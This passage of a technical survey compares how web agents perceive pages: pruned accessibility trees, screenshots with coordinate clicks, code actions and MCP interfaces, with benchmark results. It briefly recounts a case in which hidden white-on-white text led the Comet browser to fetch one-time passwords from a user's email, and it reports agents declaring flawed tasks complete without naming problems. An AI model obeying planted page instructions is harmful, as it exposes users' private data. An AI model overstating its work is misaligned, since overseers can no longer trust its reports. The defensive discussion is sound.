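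Vardanyan's scaffold passes trees of up to 50,000 characters directly to the main model and sends longer ones to a small model, which must keep all buttons and forms but may cut a list of 50 products to five. The agent sees which ids are missing and can request them. On one long task, the main model's input per page fell from 10,000 tokens to between 500 and 1,000. The agent made 34% more calls, partly to get back what the small model had cut, but the total cost fell by 57%.

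*WebChallenger* (Hwang, Zhang and Padwal, 2026) gives the model something like a table of contents for the page. A program splits the page into sections such as a menu, a form or a list of results, and a model summarizes each in one sentence. The agent's model picks the sections that seem relevant, extracts what it needs from each and condenses the results into a paragraph. If a section's summary omits the detail that matters, the agent may never open that section.

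Smarter selection takes longer. Enomoto and colleagues timed several methods on the same WorkArena pages:

| How the method chooses elements | Seconds per page |
| --- | --- |
| A pruning program tuned on similar pages | 0.10 |
| BM25 | 0.12 |
| Keep HTML elements that are also in the accessibility tree | 0.27 |
| Vector comparison | 2.95 |
| A model writes the query for the vector comparison | 13.79 |
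| A model writes weighted keywords and a program scores the elements | 28.32 |
| A model reads the page and picks elements (FocusAgent's method) | 105.69 |

The last figure overstates the cost of FocusAgent as designed. FocusAgent's original setup used a small model on accessibility trees, while Enomoto and colleagues ran a very large one on full HTML.

To find out which parts of a page pruning must keep, Enomoto and colleagues took successful runs, deleted pieces of a page and checked whether the agent then failed. In 80% of the 59 WorkArena cases, deleting a single piece, such as one element's text or one attribute, made the agent fail. The type of piece varied by site. On WebLinx, which uses saved pages from many real websites, deleting all text would have removed a necessary piece in about 60% of cases. On WorkArena the figure was about 31%, and the HTML attributes `id` and `class` mattered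 more. An accessibility tree leaves out both attributes, so an agent that reads the tree has to get the same information from roles and names, if they contain it.

In this work, a language model produced the tuned program by rewriting it repeatedly to keep as many of the page's necessary pieces as possible while cutting the page to about a fifth of its length. The program shortened each step on WorkArena from 65.7 seconds to 30.2, and the agent kept 84% of its original success rate. A builder would have to tune a new program for other kinds of sites.

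### Leaving the page on disk

The scaffold can also save the whole snapshot to a file, give the model the file's location, and let it choose how much to read. The agent then uses tokens only on the pages it opens.

Playwright offers agents its browser tools as a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting tools to models, and as a command-line program that a coding agent can run. The command-line program prints a link to a snapshot file after each action. In a video from February 2026, the Playwright team ran the same task both ways. It took 114,000 tokens with the MCP server and 26,800 with the command-line program, according to *Playwright CLI vs MCP*, a set of notes on the video.

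The demonstration favored saving output to files. According to *Why CLI*, a workshop lesson, the task was to open Playwright's website, search for "locators" and take screenshots of the documentation in four languages. The agent only had to save the images, but the MCP server also put them into the model's input, which accounts for part of the gap. The gap would be smaller for an agent that has to read each page before it acts. In the lesson's own example, an agent used six commands to open a shop, search for a snowboard and click the first result. It read two snapshots and left four files unopened.

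The comparison was soon out of date. Checkly's *CLIs are more token-efficient than MCP. Or are they?* reports that by mid-2026 the MCP server was also writing snapshots to disk and returning links. Checkly, which sells website monitoring built on Playwright, ran a shopping task three times with each tool in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The sessions ended at 48,000 to 50,000 tokens with the MCP server and 45,000 to 48,000 with the command-line program. These totals presumably include Claude Code's own instructions, which would make the relative difference look smaller. Playwright still lists the MCP server as the option that uses more tokens and describes snapshots as part of its results, so the behaviour may depend on the version or the settings.

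An agent that reads from a file also needs a way to search it. In July 2026 Playwright added `browser_find`, which searches the current tree for a word or pattern and returns the matching entries with a few lines around them, according to NewReleases' *npm @playwright/mcp 0.0.78*. As with the find tool for documents, the agent has to guess the page's wording. It can also request one branch of the tree, or only its top levels.

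### What the structure lacks

An agent that reads a page's structure depends on what the site's developers put into the markup. Canvas-based apps such as Google Sheets give it little to read, and other sites leave buttons without names. Kulikowski and More warn that an agent reading the DOM may not recognise a button if developers built it by styling and scripting a plain container.

When a dialog opens over a page, the tree may also list the buttons behind it along with the dialog's buttons, without showing which are on top. An agent may then try to click a Pay button that a cookie notice covers. Vardanyan also describes sites that put help text at the end of the page's markup to avoid layering problems, which separates the text from the box it explains in the tree.

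The structure may also contain text that people can't see. Vardanyan describes how the security team at Brave, a browser maker, hid instructions for Comet, an AI browser, in white text on a white background. When a user asked for a summary of the page, Comet followed the instructions and fetched one-time passwords from the user's email. Pruning may help, because a model that picks only relevant lines can drop the planted ones. Kerboua and colleagues report that a variant of FocusAgent made such attacks succeed much less often.

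### Combining structure with screenshots

Agents usually deal with these limits by using both the page's structure and an image of it. According to Kulikowski and More, modern agents take a list of elements from the DOM and the accessibility tree and check it against an image of the page. Vardanyan's agent receives a new tree after every action and can request a screenshot when the tree isn't enough. If it needs to click something that exists only in the image, a separate vision model finds the clickable areas and lists them with entries such as `ref=5 "14 November"`. The main model can then click them by id, as it does elsewhere. Playwright supports a similar mix, with optional tools for clicking at coordinates and a setting that adds each element's position and size to the tree.

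Another method draws numbered boxes around the clickable elements in the screenshot, and the model answers with a number. Vardanyan found that this worked with a few elements but not with a calendar whose cells were 24 pixels wide, because the labels overlapped and hid the dates. A numbered grid over the whole page had the same problem, and Vardanyan abandoned it.

Vardanyan's agent completed about 85% of 53 small browser challenges in a test called WebGames, compared with about 50% for earlier agents and 95.7% for people. The agent combined trees with screenshots, but it also had new tools, prompts and history handling, so we can't tell from the score how much the combination helped.

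Taking screenshots only on request saves tokens, but the model has to detect when it needs one. A tree that lacks the button for opening a calendar can look complete, and an agent may keep trying to type a date into a box that doesn't accept typing. Sending an image at every step avoids this but uses image tokens on every page, including the many where the tree was enough.

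## The case for screenshots and mouse coordinates

Some builders send the model only screenshots, without the page's structure. They argue that because every interface is made for people to look at, an agent that can see a screen and move a mouse can use all of them, including a spreadsheet on a canvas, a button without a name, and a desktop program with no HTML. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks on desktops, phones and the web, uses only screenshots for its main results because every platform can produce them, while an accessibility tree is useful only if each application exposes clean data about its controls. The benchmark's software can also supply trees, but it first has to convert the output of each platform's accessibility system into one format.

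Even builders who prefer structured page data see some need for screenshots. Like Vardanyan's agent, the system in *Hybrid Computer Use* (2026) works mainly from accessibility data and lets the model request a screenshot when that data isn't enough.

A screenshot also shows the agent roughly what a person would see, so it leaves out hidden text such as the white-on-white instructions that the Comet browser followed. Visible text can still mislead the model. According to Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, Claude sometimes follows instructions on a web page or inside an image even when they conflict with the user's, so Anthropic runs classifiers over the screenshots to flag such instructions. Because a screenshot shows only part of a long page, the agent also uses a step for every scroll, as it does with a tree cut to the viewport.

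### From the screenshot to the click

The scaffold captures the viewport as an image and, if necessary, shrinks it to a size the model accepts. The model replies with an action and a point, usually in pixels from the image's top left corner. The scaffold converts that point into a position on the real screen, moves the mouse there, clicks, and captures the screen again. This works without numbering the elements or identifying what is under the pointer.

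*Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), a study by the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, illustrates this with a small spreadsheet. The agent has to fill in the June total in cell C5 and save the file. It looks at a screenshot of Excel, clicks at (210, 237), then types "200" and presses Enter.

Suppose the screen measures 1,920 × 1,080 pixels and the scaffold has shrunk the picture to 1,280 × 720. To convert the model's point, the scaffold multiplies each coordinate by the ratio of the two sizes:

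$$x_{\text{screen}} = x_{\text{model}} \times \frac{W_{\text{screen}}}{W_{\text{image}}}, \qquad y_{\text{screen}} = y_{\text{model}} \times \frac{H_{\text{screen}}}{H_{\text{image}}}$$

Both ratios are 1.5 here, so 210 becomes 315 and 237 becomes 355.5, which rounds to 356. The scaffold clicks at (315, 356). Anthropic's sample code drops the fraction instead of rounding and would click at (315, 355), but one pixel makes no difference when clicking a spreadsheet cell.

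If the developer forgets this step, the scaffold clicks at (210, 237) on the real screen, which is 105 pixels too far left and 119 too high. At Excel's normal zoom, a cell is about 64 pixels wide and 20 high, so the click would land more than a column to the left and about six rows up, probably in the formula bar or the menus above the grid. The agent would then type 200 in the wrong place. The error grows with distance from the top left corner. A click meant for a button at (1,800, 1,000) lands at (1,200, 667), but a button in the corner itself works normally, which can make the fault confusing to track down.

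Macs with Retina displays cause a similar error. Their screenshots have twice as many pixels in each direction as the coordinate system that mouse commands use, so the scaffold has to halve the model's coordinates. *Tactile* (2026), which describes a system for operating Macs, lists mixing up screenshot pixels, Retina pixels and screen coordinates as a common failure. Tactile's software avoids this by expressing every position in one coordinate system and recording which part of the screen each screenshot covers.

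Companies also use different units for coordinates. Claude gives them in pixels of the screenshot it received, while Google's models use a 1,000 × 1,000 grid, whatever the size of the screen. In Google's example, the model clicks a search box at (450, 120), which on a 1,440 × 900 screen is 648 pixels across and 108 down. A scaffold written for Claude would treat those coordinates as pixels and click almost 200 pixels too far left.

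### How large the picture should be

A larger picture keeps more detail but takes more tokens, and each model has a limit. According to Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026), most Claude models of early 2026 accepted at most 1,568 pixels on the long side and 1.15 million pixels in total. Anthropic's servers silently shrank anything bigger. The model then gave coordinates for the smaller picture, but the scaffold applied them to the original. Anthropic calls this mismatch the primary cause of inaccurate clicks at high resolutions. The current version of the tool rejects oversized images with an error.

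Newer Claude models accept images up to 2,576 pixels on the long side, so a 1,920 × 1,080 screenshot needs no shrinking. It does use more tokens than a smaller one, because Anthropic counts one token per block of 28 × 28 pixels. A 1,280 × 720 screenshot takes 46 × 26 = 1,196 tokens, and a 1,920 × 1,080 screenshot takes 69 × 39 = 2,691.

These numbers weaken Playwright's argument that text uses fewer tokens than images. Enomoto and colleagues measured 6,720 tokens per step with accessibility trees, more than five times as many as the smaller picture uses. The comparison slightly favors the picture, which covers one screenful while the tree covers the whole page. A heavily pruned tree can also be smaller than a picture. H Company, which offers a browser agent with several ways of viewing pages, reports that its text mode uses the fewest tokens, but in that mode the agent can only read pages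 and follow links.

Shrinking a screenshot matters most for small targets. A 16-pixel checkbox on a 3,840 × 2,160 screen is only about 5 pixels wide after the scaffold reduces the image to 1,280 × 720. Anthropic's tool therefore has a zoom action, in which the model specifies a rectangle and the scaffold returns that part of the screen at full resolution. The model must still give its next click in the coordinates of the full screenshot, so it has to convert the target's position from the enlargement.

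Developers can also zoom the browser to enlarge the targets, or prompt the model to use the keyboard for tiny ones. Anthropic found that putting the instruction before the image helps, because the model then has the instruction when it processes the image. Neither cutting a screenshot into tiles nor drawing a coordinate grid over it gave a consistent improvement.

The operating system draws some drop-down lists outside the page, so a screenshot of the browser's viewport doesn't show them. The agent may click the same box repeatedly because every new screenshot shows it closed.

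### From numbered marks to plain coordinates

Models couldn't always point this accurately. OpenAI's GPT-4V could describe pictures well but was poor at indicating exact places in them. *Set-of-Mark Prompting Unleashes Extraordinary Visual Grounding in GPT-4V* (2023) proposed a workaround in which a program lays marks, such as numbers, over the regions of an image, and the model names a region by its mark. This helps because a language model can write a number like "7" more reliably than it can write coordinates.

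The numbered boxes that hid the dates on Vardanyan's calendar were a version of this idea. Such labels cover what they mark, and another program must first find the regions to label.

In October 2024, Anthropic released a tool that did not use the marks. The developer Simon Willison quoted its instructions, which gave the model the screen's resolution and told it to take screenshots and use a mouse and keyboard. The model answered with coordinates. Willison thought Anthropic may have caught up with Google's Gemini, which could already return boxes around objects in a picture.

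### What current tools offer

The model companies now supply ready-made sets of screen actions, and the developer supplies the computer.

| Company | How the model gives a position | Other features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Pixels of the screenshot | 17 actions, including zoom, drag and holding a key |
| OpenAI | Pixels of the screenshot | Nine actions, in an ordered list |
| Google | A 1,000 × 1,000 grid | A stated "intent" for each action; works with browsers, phones and desktops |
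| H Company | A target on the screen, which the company's platform turns into coordinates | Can fill in a stored password without showing it to the model |

Early agents took a screenshot after each action, but a model can now plan several actions together. In OpenAI's example, the model clicks a search field at (405, 157) and types "penguin" in a single reply. Claude typically ends such a batch with a screenshot to check the outcome. If an action returns an error, the scaffold skips the rest and reports which actions it ran.

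However, a click that misses doesn't produce an error. The scaffold only reports that it clicked, and most actions in Anthropic's tool return just a word such as "OK". The remaining actions in the batch then run in the wrong place, and the model can notice only when it sees the next screenshot. Playwright's agent tools, by contrast, reject an outdated id before acting. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking, and suggests telling it to take a screenshot after every step and describe what it shows.

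A developer can make coordinate clicks safer by adding a check in the scaffold. In a sample program by OpenAI, the agent may click only one control on a parcel pickup page. The program gets the control's current position from the browser, allows the click only if the point lies inside the control, and checks again just before clicking in case the page has moved. The check relies on the page's structure, so it wouldn't work for a button drawn on a canvas.

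Screenshots also accumulate in the history. At 1,196 tokens each, a hundred of them take up about 120,000 tokens. Anthropic has suggested keeping the last three by default and deleting older ones every 25 turns, so that the cached part of the input stays the same between deletions. For its newest models, Anthropic advises developers not to delete screenshots themselves, because this also invalidates the model's recorded reasoning from later steps. Its servers can clear old tool results instead.

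Anthropic and OpenAI both sell screenshot-based tools, but neither recommends them first for every job. Anthropic recommends its browser tool, which reads and acts on the page itself, for tasks that stay inside web pages. OpenAI recommends that GPT-6 Astra write code to operate the interface, and keeps the screenshot tool as an alternative. The code can still move a mouse and return screenshots, so this advice changes how the model acts more than what it sees. H Company uses screenshots by default for general web work.

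### How well it works on office tasks

The study by Artificial Analysis, published in December 2026, gives the clearest evidence that agents can work from screenshots and mouse coordinates. The study has 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. For each task, the agent gets a short brief and some Office files in a real OneDrive folder. It has 17 tools: 15 for operating the browser, one that runs several actions together, and one to finish. It gets no text from inside the document, no accessibility tree and no direct access to the files. Most tasks allow 120 turns, with a two-hour limit.

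The grader is a program with no model in it that opens the saved files and checks them item by item, giving partial credit. For the spreadsheet with the June total, it would check that C5 holds 200 and that the other cells haven't changed. This avoids a weakness of many other tests. Qian (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, audited 150 runs that five public benchmarks had marked as failures and found 15.3% of the verdicts wrong, mostly because the graders had rejected valid work.

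Three models scored 98%, and a fourth scored 97%. Most of their lost points came from two tasks in which the model has to follow a drawn line.

| Model, at maximum effort | All 52 tasks | Without the two line-following tasks | Cost with code instead of a browser |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 100% | A third ($0.94 against $2.90 per attempt) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 99.9% | About half |
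| GPT-6.1 Terra | 98% | 99.6% | About half ($0.087 against $0.17 per attempt) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 97% | 99.5% | About half |

Artificial Analysis tried to make the test harder, for example by removing shortcuts and expanding the parts of tasks that had caused failures. None of these changes produced fair tasks that separated the top models on browser use.

Clicking was no longer the main problem. Five of the seven models that Artificial Analysis audited, including Terra, Opus 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving. For each of the seven, misreading the screen caused between 48% and 100% of the lost points. In Qian's audit, failures to plan and to check results also outnumbered failures to carry out an action or find the right place for it. That audit's benchmarks covered websites, business software and desktop programs, so the pattern isn't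 limited to Office.

Misreading is harder to catch than a missed click. If a model reads 52 as 57 and types a wrong total, the next screenshot shows the total it calculated. This may partly explain why agents so rarely reported a problem. They were prompted to finish once they believed the work was complete. In 349 (87%) of the 400 finished attempts that lost points, the agent reported the work as done without naming any limitation.

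Running the task again often doesn't help either. For four models (Terra, GPT-6 Luna, Haiku 5.5 and MiMo-V2.6-Pro), between 29% and 54% of the losses were on items the model got wrong on every attempt. Comparing several attempts by the same model would not expose those errors, because the model would wrongly report the item as finished every time.

### Code on the same tasks

Artificial Analysis then gave the models the same briefs and files but replaced the browser with tools to run code, view an image and finish the task. The top models scored 2 to 3 points higher, at or close to full marks, and each attempt cost a third to a half as much. The cost gap was wider on 25 longer banking tasks, which involve a median of ten source files and allow 350 to 900 turns. On these, code cost about 80% less than the browser for Terra and about 90% less for Luna.

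The comparison put code at a slight disadvantage because some briefs named actions in the Office interface, such as cutting with Ctrl+X, and Artificial Analysis left the wording unchanged. But the tasks suited code in a more important way. Every task began and ended with an Office file, so a program could read the exact contents of a cell and write a new value without looking at a screenshot. The result is a good reason to use code when the files are available, but it doesn't show what an agent should do when they aren't, as on a hotel's booking page.

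All the tasks behind the 98% used one office suite. Excel, Word and PowerPoint are so widely used that the models had probably learned a great deal about their menus and shortcuts in training. An agent facing an obscure booking system would have to work out the interface as it went. The tests also included no sites that tried to block the agents and no pages with instructions meant to mislead them. Live sites, which a later section covers, can do both. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, used network traffic and behaviour on the page to tell six kinds of agent apart from human visitors and ordinary crawlers, with 100% accuracy in tests on their own website. Claude and Gemini had almost identical network traffic, but each could be identified by its mouse movements and key presses.

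## The case for code, files and direct interfaces instead of clicks

An agent checking the same fact on ten pages doesn't need to make a new decision after each page, but in the designs covered so far, each result usually goes back to the model before the next step. Supporters of code-based agents want the model to write one program that visits all ten pages, saves them as files and returns a few lines. If a site offers a direct interface for software, the program can use that instead of opening the page. Code cost less than the browser on Artificial Analysis's office tasks, but most web tasks start with a site that somebody else controls, not with a folder of files.

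### One program in place of ten visits

Suppose a user asks which of ten city libraries open on Sundays. With a code action, the model writes something like this:

```python
found = {}
for city in cities:
    hit = search(city + " central library opening hours")[0]
    text = fetch(hit.url)
    save("pages/" + city + ".txt", text)
    found[city] = [line for line in text.splitlines() if "Sunday" in line][:2]
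print(found)
```

The scaffold runs the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the program can call the search and page-reading tools as ordinary functions. For each city, the program searches, fetches the top result, saves its text and keeps up to two lines that mention Sunday. The model receives only what the last line prints, a short list covering all ten cities.

Counting only page visits, browsing uses about 2,500 tokens per average page, by Anthropic's estimate. The program and its output together use perhaps 500 tokens.

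| How the agent makes ten visits | Model turns, including the answer | Tokens from the visits in the last input | Total over all turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One call per turn | 11 | 25,000 | 137,500 |
| Ten calls in one turn | 2 | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| One program | 2 | about 500 | about 500 |

Prompt caching, with cache reads at a tenth of the normal price, cuts the cost of the 137,500 tokens to that of about 42,500. Many models can also request several tools at once, which saves most of the extra turns without any code. But the model must know all ten addresses before it can request the visits, so it would need one turn for the searches and another for the visits, and the pages would still fill its context window. A visit tool that summarises with a second model also keeps the pages out of the context window, but the second model has to read all 25,000 tokens, while the program's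 text filter uses no tokens.

According to Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling*, ten direct calls use roughly ten times as many tokens as a program that makes the same calls and returns a summary. The program can also use tools that run on the developer's own computers. When the code calls one of these tools, it pauses, and Anthropic's server sends the call to the developer. The developer runs the tool and returns the result, which goes to the program instead of the model. If no result arrives within about four minutes, the program gets a timeout error, and Claude typically tries again.

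### From CodeAct to search as code

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, made the first broad comparison of code with other ways of writing actions. They argued that their method, CodeAct, suits models because they have seen huge amounts of code in training but few examples of any particular JSON format. They tested 17 models on 82 tasks that usually needed several tools. The best model, a version of GPT-4, solved 74.4% of them with Python, 53.7% with actions written as text and 52.4% with JSON. Code had the highest success rate for 12 of the 17 models and took about two fewer turns on average. The weakest models solved almost nothing in any format.

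*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with 14 newer models on 309 tasks from a standard test of tool calls. Code matched or beat JSON for 11 of them. The other three, all older OpenAI models, often wrote the characters `\n` instead of an actual line break, which crashed any script longer than one line. Those crashes pulled the average for code slightly below JSON's, 77.0% against 78.6%.

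In that study, code saved tokens only above about 26 calls, because the instructions for writing programs added a fixed number of input tokens. That threshold probably doesn't apply to web pages. The test's functions only returned their arguments, so there were no long results for a program to keep out of the model's context. With 2,500-token pages, code should save tokens after a few calls. Patel and colleagues also found that Claude Sonnet 5 issued every required parallel JSON call when a task needed 70, but never issued the complete set when a task needed 100. With a program, it made all 100 calls.

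In June 2026 the search company Perplexity proposed "Search as Code", in which the agent writes programs that combine the separate stages of a search. *Programmatic Search Agents* (Qian, Yang et al., 2026) tested a version of this idea on a fixed collection of pages. All the agents used the same search pipeline, which retrieved pages, ranked them and extracted passages. The first agent could only send queries to the pipeline, the second could call each stage as a tool, and the third could combine the stages in code. Averaged over five models, the first agent answered 47.9% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions, the second 48.1% and the third 55.5%.

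Most of the gap between the tool-calling agent and the programming agent came from one model, Qwen3.8-Flash, which did very badly with separate tools. Without it, the averages are 51.5%, 54.3% and 57.2%, and writing programs beat using separate tools by about three points instead of seven. The last input and output of each run were about a third shorter with code than with queries alone. That figure measures how full the context window was at the end, not how many tokens were processed in earlier turns.

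Qian and colleagues also examined why the query-only agent missed answers. The pipeline had retrieved the right page but left out 42.7% of the passages that supported the answer. When the pipeline had returned no supporting passage, the researchers swapped one in from the same page. The agent's success rate rose by 16.7 points, and it made 64% fewer searches afterwards. An agent that controls the filtering can go back to a page it has already retrieved and extract different text, without having to guess a better query.

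*OpenSAC* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) turns Search as Code into a Python library for existing coding agents. The library has functions for searching, fetching pages, reranking results, merging ranked lists and calling a language model to extract fields. Most have a batch version that runs many requests at once. An accompanying instruction file, called a skill, covers when the agent should batch requests, which text it should save and what it should print. Developers can change the search service without rewriting the agent's programs.

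In one recorded run, a user wanted monthly figures for six labour statistics in four American states over six months. The agent wrote one program to search for all the data series in a single batch. After reading the results, it wrote a second that downloaded the series from two official data services, parsed the monthly records and produced a 24-row table. The model chose the sources, which was the only step that needed judgement, and code copied the data.

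Liu and colleagues compared OpenSAC with the built-in web search of OpenAI's Codex, using GPT-5.6 Luna for both. In WideSearch, the second benchmark, agents fill in large tables, and the score depends on how many rows are right and how many are missing.

| | Codex's own search | OpenSAC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BrowseComp accuracy (169 questions) | 82.25% | 85.21% |
| BrowseComp time per question | 473 seconds | 330 seconds |
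| BrowseComp model cost | $0.143 | $0.091 |
| WideSearch row score (166 tasks) | 60.62% | 59.78% |
| WideSearch time per task | 767 seconds | 540 seconds |
| WideSearch model cost | $0.186 | $0.163 |

OpenSAC's accuracy gain on BrowseComp could easily be chance, because it got 14 questions right that Codex's search missed and missed nine that Codex's search got right. The time saving of about 30% is more convincing because it appears on both tests. However, OpenSAC also replaced Codex's search service, so the gains may not come entirely from using code. The cost figures also exclude fees for the outside search and page-reading services.

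*Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* (Anthropic, 2026) reports larger gains from code that filters search results. Claude Opus 4.6's score on BrowseComp rose from 45.3% to 61.6%, and Sonnet 4.6's rose from 33.3% to 46.6%. Across two benchmarks, the models used 24% fewer input tokens on average. Opus still cost more to run, presumably because it wrote a lot of code and output tokens are expensive.

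The savings depend on the kind of work. On a test with 75 project-management tools, calling them from code cut Anthropic's billed input tokens by about 38% without changing accuracy. On customer-service tasks with one or two calls per turn, calling tools from code left scores unchanged and raised costs by about 8%. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* advises developers to use code when the steps are predictable and the program can return less data than it takes in. It recommends direct calls when each result should shape the next decision, as it often does in research.

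### Files as working memory

Saving the library pages to disk uses no tokens and lets the agent answer a follow-up question, such as which of the ten has a children's section, without fetching anything again. The agent can list the folder, search all ten files for "children" with a command-line tool such as grep, and read the twenty lines around a match. Only the lines it requests enter its context window.

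Files and program variables also let an agent move text without reading it. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* gives the example of copying a meeting transcript from Google Drive into a customer record. With direct calls, the model reads the transcript and then writes it out again, which can add 50,000 tokens for a two-hour meeting and introduce copying mistakes. A program instead passes the text from one function to the other. Tool descriptions can go into files too. In Anthropic's example, an agent that opened only the descriptions it needed used 2,000 tokens instead of 150,000.

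Files can also preserve details that an agent drops when it shortens its history, like the order number missing from Vardanyan's compressed log. The agent in *Forget Freely, Grep Later* (Yang, Shi and Zhao, 2026) summarises its history whenever the context window is nearly full, as many agents do, but also writes every message and tool result to a plain text file. After the first summary, it gets a tool that searches this file for a pattern and returns the matching lines with some surrounding text.

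The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter model separately with each of several memory methods, using a context window of about 33,000 tokens. One test gave the agent up to 968,000 tokens of records, then asked for specific values or counts. The agent with the searchable file answered 95% to 97% correctly, while agents that only summarised or deleted old results got at most 21%. This test was ideal for exact search because a question about a record names the record. On a harder test with three research questions per session, the agent with the file beat the one that only summarised by 8.8 points.

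Like the find tool, exact search depends on the agent guessing the wording. Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering*, compared two ways of answering questions about large collections of program files. An agent with a vector index like OpenResearcher's answered 65.2% correctly. An agent that sent a helper agent to search the files with tools like grep and report back answered 46.2% correctly, at more than twice the cost per correct answer. Part of the difference comes from using a helper, since 41.8% of that design's failures happened in the hand-off between the two agents, usually with no sign of trouble in the answer. Even *From Everything-is-a-File to Files-Are-All-You-Need* (2026), an essay in favour of files, accepts that very large document collections need an index.

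### Interfaces made for software

The labour-statistics agent didn't have to read web pages because both data services have an API, a set of addresses that return data to programs. Using an API normally means reading its documentation and writing code for it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, removes much of that work. A service runs an MCP server that lists the name, description and arguments of each tool it offers, and any compatible agent can read the list and call the tools.

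*MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (Steiner, Peeters and Bizer, 2025) compared clicking with direct interfaces by having agents do the same 91 tasks in four online shops built for the study. The tasks included finding every offer for a certain processor and checking out. One agent clicked through the pages using the accessibility tree. Others called each shop's MCP tools or used NLWeb, a variant in which every shop answers plain-language questions in one standard data format.

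| Average over four models | Web pages | MCP | NLWeb |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F1 score (1 is perfect) | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Tokens per task | 241,000 | 140,000 | 71,000 |
| Time per task | 291 seconds | 62 seconds | 53 seconds |

Some of the direct interfaces' gain in F1 may come from their better search engine, which compared meanings, while the browsing agent had to use each shop's ordinary search box. On vague requests, such as finding a keyboard suited to working remotely, the browsing agent scored 0.63 against MCP's 0.59. The tests also used models from 2025 without prompt caching, and caching would have narrowed the cost gap.

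Adoption is widespread among developers but much lower among ordinary websites. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) counted 16,956 MCP servers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and 2,437 in one large registry. Anyone can publish a server there, so the counts don't show how many shops, airlines or councils offer one for their own site.

A newer proposal, WebMCP, puts the tools in the web page. Google Chrome Labs' *WebMCP* demonstrates this with a booking page that registers a function called `bookSlot`, which takes a date, time, name and email address. The browser passes the function's description to the agent, the agent supplies the four values, and the page's code makes the booking. Without the function, the agent would have to search about 40 page elements to find the right controls. The function runs in the page where the user has already logged in, so the site doesn't need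 a separate login for agents, and the user can watch.

*WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites* (Southern, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Shopify and Cloudflare were building WebMCP into live products by August 2026. WebMCP was still a draft, though, and *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents* (Nabors, 2026) notes that it was not on the path to becoming an official web standard and that its designers had removed or renamed several functions that year. Chrome offers it as a trial. According to the trial proposal, *Intent to Experiment*, site owners are expected to write the tools themselves.

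Until most sites offer structured interfaces, agents need a fallback. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) proposes that each site publish a file stating whether agents should use an API, MCP or the page itself. An agent would use an API or MCP where available and otherwise read the page. Code actions also work on sites without these interfaces, since the library program uses only search and page text.

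### When the program is wrong

The library program can fail without producing an error. If a page gives the hours as "Sun 11–4", the filter finds no line containing "Sunday" and stores an empty list, which the model may take to mean the library is closed. If the top search result is a library in another town with the same name, the program returns that library's hours in the expected format. A model reading the pages would have a good chance of noticing either problem.

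Builders reply that programs should report their errors. OpenAI tells developers to define the fields each tool returns and to have the program return a clear failure message when a required result is missing. OpenSAC's batch functions return either data or an error for each request, so a program can retry only the requests that failed. The medical agent in *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (2026) falls back to an ordinary tool call whenever its generated program fails a check or crashes.

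These measures catch missing results better than wrong ones. To catch hours from the wrong town, the program would have to print each page's title and address beside the hours, and the model would have to look at them. The model can also open any saved page that seems odd, but something has to prompt it to check.

Programs also crash. In a test by Qian and colleagues with limits of 10 to 50 model decisions, 27 of the programming agent's 640 runs failed to execute, compared with one of the query-only agent's. With only ten decisions allowed, the programming agent did slightly worse than the query-only agent, at 35.2% to 39.1%. With 30 or more, it led by about 12 to 13 points. An agent that writes programs seems to need some spare decisions to check results and correct its code.

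A loop that makes changes is riskier than one that only reads. A faulty program could cancel ten bookings before the model saw the first result, and a retry could place an order twice. OpenAI therefore recommends direct calls for actions that need approval, and asks developers to design tools so that a repeated call does no further harm. Anthropic doesn't allow programs to call its browser and computer-use tools, so Claude can't put clicks made with those tools inside a loop.

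Model-written code also needs isolation, because a mistake or an instruction planted on a web page could make it delete files or send private data elsewhere. Anthropic lists sandboxing, resource limits and monitoring as overhead that direct tool calls avoid. OpenAI runs model-written programs in a fresh environment with no network connection, general file system or installed packages, and they can reach the outside world only through tools a developer has enabled. The DrugClaw agent checks each program before running it, rejects loops that might never end and permits only listed imports.

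Tighter isolation removes some of the advantages of code. Wang and colleagues counted the free use of existing Python packages among CodeAct's main advantages, but OpenAI's environment doesn't allow any packages. It also keeps nothing between programs, so an agent can't save ten library pages and search them later unless the developer supplies a tool for storing files.

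## Does a fuller view of the page help or hurt the agent?

Builders have long assumed that a web agent does better when it sees less of the page. The survey *Efficient GUI Agents* (2026) treats surplus page text as the main inefficiency for agents that read the DOM or the accessibility tree, and mentions DOMs of up to 800,000 tokens. Few models could take in that much, and researchers expected the irrelevant parts to distract those that could.

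The early evidence was thin. *Improving LLM-based Autonomous Web Agents with Filtering* (Guo, Koh and Li, 2026) reports experiments from 2023 that used a small trained model to score every entry in the accessibility tree and kept only the top half. On WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on working copies of a shop, a forum and other sites, the success rate of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, rose from 1.97% to 2.96%. The rate for GPT-3.5, which could already take in most of the tree, fell from 6.65% to 5.84%. Each change amounts to fewer than ten tasks and could be chance.

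In *Read More, Think More* (April 2026), Enomoto and colleagues argued that weaker models do better with the short accessibility tree and stronger ones with the full HTML. Gaur and Lane (2026) disagree about the stronger models. In *Signal-Driven Observation for Long-Horizon Web Agents*, they argue that any agent that rereads 20,000 to 80,000 tokens of page before every click will gradually lose track of its task, however large its context window. They cite Enomoto and colleagues' result as a counterpoint, but their own paper proposes a design without testing it.

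### HTML against the accessibility tree

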